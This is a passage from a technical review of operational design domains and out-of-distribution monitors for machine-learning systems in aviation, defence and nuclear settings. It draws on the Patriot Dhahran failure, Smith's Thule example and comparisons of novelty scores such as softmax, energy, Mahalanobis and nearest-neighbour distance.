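| Weather | No rain, snow or fog | Weather station or visibility sensor |
| Sensor health | Calibrated within the past six months | Maintenance log, or a test signal of known strength |
| Software | The exact version that the testers used | Version number |
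| Running time | At most eight hours since the last restart | System clock |

The limits on weather and time of day come from a list of limits for aircraft by Torens and Gupta (2025) of the German Aerospace Center. Their list also includes altitude and a geofence (a boundary drawn on a map). The other limits in the table are illustrative.

Many of these measurements come from instruments that the model does not use. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the model receives only a camera image. The ODD requires the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a pitch between −8 and 0 degrees and a roll between −10 and 10 degrees. In a real aircraft, satellite navigation would supply the position and inertial sensors would supply the angles. A dirty lens could ruin the image without affecting the other measurements.

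The same separation means that neither instrument can detect the dirt. A monitor can check a declared condition only if an instrument measures it. The ODD in this experiment also required clear daylight and good weather, but the image records contained no information about weather or lighting, so the monitor could check only position and angles. When the researchers added artificial fog, blur and glare to the images, the position and angle values stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the changes.

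### What European rules require

EASA's March 2024 guidance defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a machine-learning component is "specifically designed to function as intended". Besides a range for each parameter, the definition covers how often different values occur within that range, and it lets the range for one parameter depend on the value of another. Suppose testers tried a runway camera in rain by day and in dry weather at night. Separate checks on rain and darkness would both pass a rainy night, although nobody had tested one. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, so a team is unlikely to test them all.

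The guidance also uses "inlier" for a value that falls inside the ODD only because of a data-handling error. If the limits are −10 to 45 °C and a reading of 40 °F arrives without conversion, the monitor will accept it as 40 °C, although the true temperature is about 4 °C.

None of this is binding yet. EASA described the 2024 document as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. According to its September 2026 paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026), EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a draft third issue of the guidance in June 2026 for ten weeks of comment. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second regulatory proposal would follow in 2026, but the September paper does not list one. The hardest part for developers is defining the ODD.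 *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA requires an ODD without giving further guidance on how to define it, and proposes a standard table for doing so.

The EU's AI Act is a general law that came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy at which the provider tested and validated it, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. It does not require the system to check for those circumstances while it runs. The Act exempts systems built exclusively for military use, so it would not cover a missile-warning system. It affects aviation indirectly, and EASA proposed its 2025 specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains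 Article 13.

### Dhahran, 1991: a limit on running time

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that finds incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Engineers wrote its rules rather than training it on data. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

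GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the computer handled time. After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the object should appear next. It processed only the echoes from the range gate, a window around that position. If the object appeared inside the window, the computer confirmed it as a Scud.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends (0.000110011001100…), and the computer's 24-bit registers had to cut it short. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about 0.000000095. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, and

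3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

GAO calculated the effect for several running times:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. Either distance was far too large for the system to track a Scud, since it would already lose one after about 20 hours.

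The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and to run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, the Army generally kept its Patriot batteries in permanent positions. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials said the system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%. Since the shift grew in proportion to running time, this meant a limit of 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours, but the Army did not do the calculation. Its officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users ran their systems for less than eight hours.

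They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and the corrected software reached the battery the next day.

A single rule would have flagged the problem:

If the time since the last restart exceeds 8 hours, warn the operator that the system is outside its validated conditions.

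The computer's clock already measured the time since the last restart, and its error was far too small to affect a limit measured in hours. Restarting set the clock back to zero and took only 60 to 90 seconds. With this rule, the computer would have displayed the warning for at least 92 hours before the attack. Even a limit of 20 hours would have given more than three days of warning. The engineers could have written the rule without knowing about binary fractions, because they only needed to know how long their tests had lasted.

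To track a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. If the times recorded for both pulses are too small by nearly the same amount, the errors almost cancel when the computer subtracts one from the other. Skeel found that they didn't cancel because programmers updating the software for fast missiles had added a more accurate time conversion in some of the places it was needed, but not all. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one. If Skeel is right, the update made long running times dangerous, so the list should also have included the software version.

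The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, so a version check would have warned operators after every update, and they might soon have ignored it. A speed check would have had the same problem, because the system was originally designed for targets flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour and every Scud would have triggered a warning. When the system's use changes, someone has to test it again and revise the list of limits, which takes data. American commanders had decided not to attach external data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown. The Army learned about the shift only because the Israelis did use recorders.

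### When the list does not match the data

A declared limit is useful only if it matches the conditions in which someone measured the model's accuracy. This match needs checking because only about 64% of the training images in the runway dataset from the first section were inside the ODD for the task. Dario and colleagues conclude from this that it is difficult to apply one definition of the ODD to both an aircraft and a set of images. They checked only position and angles, so the 64% does not show how many images met every condition in the ODD.

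Training on images from outside the ODD is not necessarily harmful, and the extra variety might help the model. Testing on them is more of a problem because it can overstate how well the model works where people intend to use it. Suppose a model is right on 95% of images outside the ODD and 80% of those inside it. If the test set has the same 64% share of images inside the ODD, the overall accuracy will be about 85%.

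Conversely, an ODD can include regions that the training data do not adequately cover, as Hodge and colleagues describe. The monitor would report no problem there, because the conditions are within the ODD, although nobody has good evidence that the model works in them. Running the ODD monitor over the training and test sets before release would expose images outside the limits, and counting the images in each part of the ODD would reveal gaps in coverage.

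A flag from an ODD monitor means that the measured accuracy no longer applies. The real accuracy could be higher or lower, so a flag doesn't prove that the model is wrong. In the runway experiment, the model had been right about most of the images that the monitor rejected.

### The condition nobody thought of

People can list only the conditions that occur to them. Smith (1985) made a similar argument about program verification, the attempt to prove programs correct, in *The Limits of Correctness*. His main example was the Moon alarm at Thule.

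A verifier begins with a program, which gives the steps, and a specification, which describes the result. The proof shows that any computer following the program will meet the specification. Smith imagines a program meant to split a number C into two factors, with the specification that A × B = C. The programmer enters 14 and expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification, and the program could return 1 and the number itself every time. The programmer then adds that neither answer may be 1, and a new version returns −1 and −14.

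The proof misses these mistakes because the program and the specification both come from the same simplified picture of the task, which Smith calls a model (a broader use of the word than in machine learning). Verification compares the two descriptions with each other, not with the world, so Smith wanted to call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. The designers' model at Thule left out the Moon, and he saw no reason to think that writing a formal specification would have made them remember it. *The Moonrise Problem*, a later essay on the same paper, says more bluntly that engineers who forget moonrise when writing the program will also forget it when writing the specification.

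An operational design domain (ODD) is another description by the people who designed the system, so it can omit conditions they didn't foresee. A list for Thule might have covered the power supply, the equipment temperature and the state of the antennas, and all of these could have been within limits when the radar mistook the rising Moon for a missile attack. A longer list would have been more likely to include the Moon, but no list could be complete. Smith gives the example of a refrigerator, whose specification would probably not say that it only has to work upright, inside the Earth's atmosphere and when not spinning at 10,000 revolutions per minute.

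EASA's guidance allows for this problem by defining a "novelty" as data that the current ODD accepts but that a better ODD, with at least one more parameter, would exclude. Developers can analyse the novelty and update the list of parameters. Thule's engineers did something similar with the Moon Gater. Operators could easily tell when to switch it on because astronomers can predict moonrise precisely, but each later cause of false reports needed its own remedy.

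Smith's argument is weaker against the rule for Dhahran. In support of Smith, the blogger egdaylight quotes the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. The Patriot's designers had not planned for long running times, but programmers had also made a coding mistake. An attempt to prove that the clock conversion stayed accurate for 100 hours would have failed and exposed the mistake, but a proof covering only the first few hours might have succeeded. The rule based on the length of the tests avoids this difficulty because it treats all longer running times as untested, even if no one has thought of a reason why they might be dangerous.

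### Do monitors that learn from data escape the argument?

An ODD monitor accepts any condition that nobody listed. A monitor that learns from data instead stores what past inputs looked like and flags new ones that differ in the variables it receives. In principle, it could flag an echo from the Moon even if nobody had anticipated one.

But people still choose which variables the monitor checks. Thule's radar probably measured the Moon as being close, so a monitor given only distances might not have flagged the echoes. One that was also given each echo's strength and duration would have had a better chance of flagging them. Dario and colleagues built a simple learned monitor that reduces each runway image to four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It can flag a foggy image even though fog is not one of the four, but it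 might miss a truck parked on the runway, because the truck could leave all four numbers almost unchanged.

A learned monitor on the Patriot would have flagged hour 100 if its inputs included the running time and all its recordings came from shorter runs. With only radar echoes as input, it would probably have missed the problem, because the fault was in the computer's timing and the echoes could have looked normal.

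Recording many variables makes it less likely that an important one is missing, but it causes more unnecessary flags. If each check flags 1% of normal inputs and the checks are independent, four checks will flag about 4% of normal inputs, and a hundred will flag about 63%. Developers can loosen each limit to compensate, but then each check will miss more real problems.

People also choose the training data. *The Moonrise Problem* points out that developers would have to invent examples of a nuclear attack. Engineers who forget the Moon in a specification will also forget it in artificial data. A few months of real recordings from Thule would have included the Moon, but a monitor trained on them might have learned that the Moon's echo was normal and passed it to a program that still mistook it for missiles.

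The essay is nonetheless more hopeful than Smith. It describes a future model that learns from real data such as satellite images, radar readings and news reports. Developers would look inside the model for the variable that represents a nuclear attack, and try to prove that it matches what people mean by the term. Such a system might handle a moonrise that its engineers had never considered. However, the plan depends on the model already predicting well in unfamiliar conditions, which is in doubt when a pipeline leaves its validated conditions.

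Smith's argument therefore still applies to learned monitors, but less strongly. Engineers no longer have to foresee that 100 hours of running time will cause a fault, but they must still record the running time, which is much easier. A sensible precaution is to record measurements that take little effort to collect, even when nobody yet knows why they would matter.

Smith trusted experience more than proof. He wrote that programs usually gain acceptance by working reliably for a long time in the setting where people will use them, with room for failure along the way. He did not think simulation could replace this experience, because the simulation comes from the same incomplete model as the program. A hospital can get such experience fairly safely by running a new alarm silently for several months while nurses care for patients as usual. Running a missile-warning system for years can also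 reveal new causes of false alarms, but without a real attack it provides no direct evidence of how often the system would miss one.

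## Scoring how unfamiliar a single input is

A learned monitor gives each input a novelty score. A higher score means the input is less like the data the developers already have, and the monitor flags any input whose score exceeds a threshold. Researchers have proposed many novelty scores in the past ten years, which differ mainly in which part of the model they use.

A classifier network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new numbers. The second-to-last layer produces the features, often a few hundred numbers that summarise the input. The last layer combines the features into the class scores that softmax turns into probabilities. A monitor can use the probabilities, the class scores, the features or the raw input.

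Developers usually set the threshold using familiar data alone. They compute the novelty score for familiar inputs held out of training and choose, for example, the value that 95% of the scores fall below. The monitor will then flag about 5% of familiar inputs unnecessarily. This method can't estimate how many OOD inputs the monitor will catch, because it uses none. To compare novelty scores in experiments, researchers often use the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

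### Scores from the model's output

The simplest novelty score is one minus the highest class probability:

s(x) = 1 − max p(c | x), where the maximum is over the classes c.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the probability a classifier assigns to its top class (the maximum softmax probability) as a baseline score. This score works with any trained classifier and needs no extra data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says their baseline was still hard to beat five years later.

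Hendrycks and Gimpel did not think the probabilities could be trusted on their own. When they fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits received even higher confidence. This score fails when a network is as confident about out-of-distribution inputs as about familiar ones, or when familiar inputs are ambiguous enough to lower its confidence.

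Softmax ignores the size of the class scores, so scores of 12 and 5 give the same 99.9% confidence as scores of 2 and −5. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the size:

E(x) = −log Σ e^(f_c(x)), where f_c(x) is the score of class c and the sum is over all classes.

When one class score is much larger than the rest, the energy is roughly the negative of that score, so about −12 and −2 here. Training raises the score of the correct class, so familiar inputs have low energy, and the monitor flags inputs whose energy is too high. In one of the paper's examples, a network gave a familiar photograph a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of OOD images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the monitor wrongly accepted 51% of OOD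 images using softmax and 33% using energy. On pictures of textures, however, using energy instead of softmax lowered the AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Energy does not solve the extrapolation problem. For the toy warning system in the first section, the energy is −4.1 at x = 4, the edge of its training data, and −31 at x = 22. An energy monitor would therefore score the absurd reading of 22 as more familiar than anything in the training data.

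### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features are from the average features of the nearest class, relative to their normal variation. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied it to neural networks. Developers run the training data through the network and calculate the mean feature vector μ_c for each class. They also calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. For an input with features z, the score is

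M(x) = min (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c), where the minimum is over the classes c.

The 2018 method calculated this at every layer, after changing the input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, and combined the results using fitted weights. Later versions typically use only the second-to-last layer.

To see what the distance adds, suppose a ward alarm has two features, z₁ and z₂, based on a patient's heart rate and breathing rate. Stable patients average 0 on both, and patients about to collapse average 3. Within each group, each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so a patient with a fast heart rate usually breathes fast too. A model that fits these data well gives "no event" a score of 0 and "event" a score of (5/3)(z₁ + z₂) − 5.

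A typical patient before a collapse has features (3, 3), which gives an event score of 5 and a softmax confidence of 99.3%. Another patient has a very fast heart rate but nearly normal breathing, with features (5, 1). These also add up to 6, so the class scores, the softmax confidence and the energy are the same for both patients. No monitor that uses only the class scores can tell them apart.

The Mahalanobis score can. The second patient is 2 above the collapse group's mean on one feature and 2 below it on the other, so

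M = (2² + 2² + 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2) / (1 − 0.8²) = 14.4 / 0.36 = 40.

If the features follow a bell curve, 99% of patients in the group score below 9.2, and a monitor with that threshold would reject this patient's reading. A patient at (5, 5) is the same straight-line distance from the mean but scores only 4.4, because high values of both features often occur together. The reading at (5, 1) could come from a loose electrode or from a heart-rhythm disorder missing from the training records. The rejection means the tests do not support the 99.3%, but the patient may still need urgent help.

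The Mahalanobis score works best when each class forms a single cloud and all the clouds have a similar shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this assumption by storing the features of every training input, after scaling each feature vector to length 1. The score is the distance to the kth nearest stored vector:

r(x) = ‖z/‖z‖ − z₍ₖ₎‖.

Using the distance to the fifth or tenth nearest neighbour instead of the first reduces the chance that one strange training example makes a strange input look normal. Scaling feature vectors to a fixed length discards their original length, so doubling every feature leaves the score unchanged.

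A box monitor needs less computation and applies the range check from the previous section to the network's internal units. For each class, developers record the lowest and highest activation of each unit j, lⱼ and uⱼ, over the training inputs. When the network assigns a new input to that class, the monitor flags it if any unit's activation aⱼ is below lⱼ or above uⱼ. The recorded ranges act as the threshold, and developers can widen them to reduce unnecessary flags. *Outside the Box* (2019) reported that such monitors were effective at detecting novel inputs on common image benchmarks. However, they check each unit separately, so they can miss unusual combinations of activations that are each within range. If both features in the ward example ranged from 0.5 to 5.5 in the collapse group, the patient at (5, 1) would be inside the box.

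### Disagreement and reconstruction error

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train on the same task from different random starting points. The training data push them towards similar answers on familiar inputs, but they may give different answers elsewhere. For a numerical output, the novelty score is the variance of the M answers around their mean f̄(x):

u(x) = (1/M) Σ (f_m(x) − f̄(x))².

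A cheaper method, called dropout, runs one network many times with different units switched off at random and measures the variance of its answers.

The disagreement threshold for flagging an input is hard to set. *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2023) tested an ensemble of ten networks on a simulated nuclear reactor. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of disagreement on the training data, the monitor flagged 948 (23%) of the 4,104 test points that the ensemble had estimated accurately. This threshold was too strict because the networks hardly disagreed on the data they had learned from. The best threshold was far above any disagreement seen in training, but finding it required the correct answers for the test data. An ensemble can also miss an OOD input if its members, which share the same data and design, all make the same mistake.

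An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the input and x̂ is the rebuilt version. Since the network is trained only on familiar inputs, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. However, some unfamiliar inputs are easy to rebuild, probably including those from a broken sensor that reports the same value every second.

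Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025) combined these two approaches in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*. Their network forecast the motion of a simulated ferry or an indoor robot and then reconstructed its own forecast. They set thresholds for the reconstruction error and for the forecast's variance under dropout, each at the mean plus a few standard deviations on familiar data. The method reached AUROCs of up to 98% for the ferry in wind, waves and currents, and up to 96% for the robot with noise added to its position data. In the robot tests, 51% of forecasts had a high reconstruction error but none had high variance under dropout, so a monitor that used only the variance would have flagged nothing.

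### When OOD data look more likely than familiar data

Low probability density is not always a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a generative model, which learns a density p(x) for whole inputs, can give unfamiliar inputs a higher density than familiar ones. They trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

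New photographs of the familiar kind averaged 3.464 bits per value, and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model rated a house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a familiar kind of photograph. Two other types of generative model also rated the unfamiliar images as more likely, as did a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate the photographs as more likely.

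The paper attributes the effect partly to the variance of the data. As a simpler case, suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The single most likely input is all zeros, but real inputs almost never come close to it because their squared values add up to around 3,072. A nearly blank input can therefore have a very high density without resembling any real input.

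A monitor could also flag inputs whose likelihood is suspiciously high, which would catch the house numbers. However, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a typical input can be defined in several ways, that these definitions can lead to very different detection results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

### Easy benchmarks and hard ones

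Many benchmarks use OOD inputs that have little to do with the original task. Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax score reached 95% when a classifier of small objects received photographs of scenes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Non-parametric Density Estimation* (2025), Ly, Nizinski and colleagues reported an average AUROC of at least 91% on eight OOD datasets for networks that infer how uranium ore concentrate was processed. Such results are useful if the likely fault is a camera pointing at the wrong thing.

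Results are much worse when the change is subtle. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a network that had learned to label parts of speech from newspaper articles. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text was 80% for tweets but only 61% for blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The network's average confidence on the blogs was 93%.

Li and colleagues found similar problems in much newer models. They tested 14 image networks with several unfamiliarity scores calculated from the class scores. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the monitors also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. In a smaller experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to learn to tell cats from dogs. Monitors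 did worse still on a language model that judged how two sentences relate. They accepted more than 95% of the sentence pairs from one outside dataset and 92% from another. A monitor that ignored the input would have accepted 95%.

Sensor degradation can fall into either group, because how hard it is to detect depends on how much noise or drift the researchers add. The 96% for the noisy robot would probably fall with weaker noise, just as a slight change in brightness is harder to detect than a large one. An AUROC for a degraded sensor should therefore be reported with the size of the fault.

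### Unfamiliar accidents in a nuclear plant

In *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), Aseeri tested a novelty monitor on simulated nuclear power plant accidents. The simulator recorded pressures, temperatures, flows and radiation every ten seconds. Aseeri trained a network to recognise four kinds of accident, including loss of coolant and a break in the main steam line, then tested it on 482 runs of five kinds of event absent from its training data.

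The network converts each window of 30 readings into a feature vector, and the monitor measures the distance to the fifth nearest vector from training. The score for a whole run is the highest score of any window. To choose a threshold, Aseeri ranked the scores of m = 142 held-out runs of the known accidents and took the kth smallest, where

k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the share of known accidents that the operator is willing to flag by mistake. For α = 5%, k is 136. If a new run of a known accident comes from the same source as those 142, it is equally likely to take any of the 143 places in the combined ranking. Only seven of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a mistaken flag is at most 7/143, or 4.9%. This method, called conformal calibration, works for any score, but the guarantee covers only known accidents. It does not promise to catch unknown ones.

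Most of the methods described above appeared in the comparison:

| Novelty score | AUROC, average over five training runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 88.4% | 5.1 points |
| Mahalanobis | 82.0% | 6.4 points |
| Disagreement under dropout | 81.1% | 6.4 points |
| Reconstruction error | 80.3% | 0.4 points |
| Energy | 79.6% | 7.6 points |
| Softmax confidence | 78.4% | 7.9 points |

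The standard deviations are large enough that the order of the methods below first place means little. Nearest-neighbour distance has a clearer lead, but the result comes from only one experiment.

With a target false-alarm rate of 5% and an extra safety margin, the monitor mistakenly flagged 3.8% of known accidents and caught 81% of unknown events. It caught essentially every run in four of the five unknown groups, typically in the first window, about 290 seconds after the start. In the fifth group, moderator dilution, it caught only 8.8%. In these accidents, water slowly dilutes the boron that restrains the nuclear reaction, so each window looks nearly normal. The 8.8% is an average across five separately trained versions of the network, one of which caught about 44% of the dilutions while the other four caught almost none.

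Nearest-neighbour distance alone catches nearly all small leaks from a pipe called the letdown line, but an earlier version of the monitor, which took the maximum of this distance and two other scores, caught only 13%. The other two scores had larger values and determined the threshold, so the nearest-neighbour distance had little effect. Changing the score did not improve detection of dilution. The monitor can also miss serious accidents that are absent from its training data. When Aseeri removed steam-line breaks from that data, the monitor caught only 36% of them, probably because they resemble the accidents that remained.

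Limiting mistaken flags can also make the monitor miss unknown events. With a 1% target and the safety margin, 142 runs were too few to calculate a finite threshold, so the monitor flagged nothing. Without the margin, it caught about 63% of unknown events. These results come from simulations, where runs of known accidents were almost identical to the training data. A real plant has ageing sensors and operators who intervene, and Aseeri recommends recalibrating the threshold periodically on recent runs.

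### Can any detector work without assumptions?

In ordinary learning theory, some methods are proven to approach the best available rule as they receive more data, whatever the data look like. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has no such general guarantee, because the learner trains only on familiar data, and the same familiar data can occur with many different kinds of OOD data.

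For example, suppose familiar readings are spread evenly between 0 and 4. If all OOD readings are near 10, the best rule accepts everything up to 4. If OOD readings are common and all fall between 3 and 4, the best rule rejects anything above 3. The training data are identical in both cases, so no amount of them would reveal which rule to use.

This example depends on overlap, but Fang and colleagues also proved impossibility results for cases where familiar and OOD inputs never overlap. In those cases, for the standard fully connected networks they studied, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors have a finite number of possible inputs, but even a small image has far too many possible versions for anyone to collect. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, though they are more optimistic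 about images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, replied that modest assumptions can make the problem solvable. They confirmed that a lack of overlap between familiar and OOD data is not enough by itself, and disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. But if every OOD input is more than some fixed distance τ from every possible familiar input, then anything within τ of a training example must be familiar. A monitor that accepts only those inputs will never accept an OOD input, and its unnecessary flags become rarer as the training set grows. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. They also proved that detection is learnable if the familiar and OOD data do not overlap and either has a sufficiently smooth density.

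The proof helps to explain why distance scores work on easy benchmarks, where there is a real gap between the two kinds of data. It is less reassuring for an alerting pipeline, where inputs can change gradually without jumping across a gap, as when a sensor drifts slightly each day or boron is slowly diluted. Even with a gap, filling the familiar region with examples can be impractical. If the region is ten times as wide as τ in each direction, dividing it into cells of width τ gives 100 cells for two features and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. The method can still work because real data usually occupy only a small part of that space.

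### Do the scores answer the wrong questions?

Li and colleagues think the usual methods have a more basic fault than poor tuning. Scores based on the output measure how unsure the model is about which class to choose, and scores based on features measure how far the features are from those in training. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source. A photograph of a dog and a ball may be familiar, but the model could be unsure which label to give it. When Li and colleagues compared familiar photographs that fit several labels with OOD photographs, the AUROC was only about 60%.

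One study measured how much of the difficulty in detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images comes from a network's features. For each network, it trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which a real monitor could not do because it has no OOD examples. On difficult datasets, even this classifier could not fully separate the two, so the features had already lost some of the necessary information. In other cases the information was there, but irrelevant features obscured it. Choosing the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average. However, the best choice for one set of OOD images made detection worse on others, so developers cannot make this choice before they know what kind of OOD images they need to detect.

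More training data does not necessarily help an ensemble or a similar method detect unfamiliar inputs. As the training set grows, the plausible versions of a network make more similar predictions, even on inputs unlike any in the set. In an experiment that modeled uncertainty only in a network's last layer, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse with more training data.

Their objection to likelihood scores is mathematical. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is an OOD input are

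[p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar)] × the prior odds.

A generative model that learns from familiar data provides only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar readings follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD readings follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of −2 and 2 have the same likelihood under a perfect model of the familiar data. But −2 is about 400 times more likely in the familiar data than in the OOD data, while 2 is about seven times more likely in the OOD data. A more accurate model of the familiar data can't resolve this. On real image features, detection improved steadily as the researchers replaced the measured covariance with a cruder one that ignored correlations, the same kind of information that exposed the patient at (5, 1).

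One way to supply the missing half of the ratio is to train with examples of OOD inputs. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a network trained to be uncertain about a large collection of other images accepted 8.5% of OOD images, down from 51%. But in a similar experiment, Li and colleagues found that this training reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for inputs similar to the examples in that class. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "anything else" examples, could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

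This critique has reasonable replies. Engineers responsible for a pipeline often know its common faults, and can record what happens when an electrode comes loose or a lens gets dirty. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class can work if its examples represent the inputs the system will meet. They also found that pretraining on large and varied datasets generally improves detection. The letdown-line leaks in Aseeri's experiment show that a better score can sometimes recover information the features already contain.

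For an alerting system, the origin of an input may not matter much. An operator wants to know whether anyone has measured the model's accuracy on similar inputs, and the input's distance from tested inputs is a fairly direct, though imperfect, indication. But this distance is useful only if the features used to compute it preserve the relevant difference. Developers often train models to ignore changes in brightness or position so that accuracy doesn't suffer. The better this training works, the less the features reflect such changes, so detecting them may require a separate check on the raw input.

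### What "distribution" means for a pretrained model

For a small network trained only on the developers' own data, "in-distribution" can mean similar to the training set. The term is more ambiguous for large pretrained models, which learn general features from an enormous collection of data, often gathered from the internet, before other developers adapt them to a task. Those developers usually cannot list everything in the collection, so they cannot check whether a new input resembles something in it.

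In their experiments, Li and colleagues treated only the images in ImageNet, a standard dataset of labelled photographs, as familiar. One of their networks, DINOv2, had already learned from an internet-scale set of images, which probably included some of the objects in their OOD images. "Distribution" here therefore meant a reference set that the researchers had chosen. Even with this much pretraining, the best possible separation of familiar from OOD images on a hard test was more than five percentage points short of perfect.

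For an alerting pipeline, an input's distance from the validation set is a better measure of unfamiliarity than its distance from the training data. A pretrained model may have seen thousands of foggy runways, but if developers validated its landing software only in clear weather, nobody knows how accurate the software is in fog. Measuring distance from the validation set could flag a foggy image that might seem familiar when compared with the pretraining data. Training data can mislead in smaller projects too. If a nearest-neighbour monitor had stored the runway images that Dario and colleagues removed, it would have treated similar views as familiar.

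A threshold set on training examples can be too strict, because a model often behaves unusually well on examples it has learned from, as the ensemble in Wang and colleagues' experiment did. Developers can instead split the validation cases in two, store the features of one part as the reference, and use the other to set the threshold. Cases from the same patient or storm should stay in the same part, because near-copies across the two parts would make the distances look too small.

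A validation set is usually much smaller than a training set, so it leaves more gaps and causes more unnecessary flags. The gaps matter most for real events, which may be very rare in the data. If a set contains 10,000 quiet nights and 12 emergencies, the next emergency is likely to be far from all of them, and the monitor may flag a correct alert as doubtful when someone needs to act on it. The monitor should also store whether the model got each validation case right, because being close to a case it got wrong is no reason to trust its answer.

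## How many errors the monitors catch, and at what cost

A novelty score measures how unfamiliar an input is, but someone who relies on an alert also needs to know whether the model is wrong. Because the unfamiliar inputs are often not the ones the model gets wrong, a monitor that is excellent at finding them may miss many errors and discard many correct results.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

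Guérin and colleagues measured this gap by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which flags every OOD image and no familiar ones. This was possible because they had assembled the test sets and knew which images were OOD. They paired three standard sets of familiar images with nine OOD sets each and ran two networks on all 27 combinations. The OOD sets contained new kinds of object, altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated), or images crafted to deceive the network.

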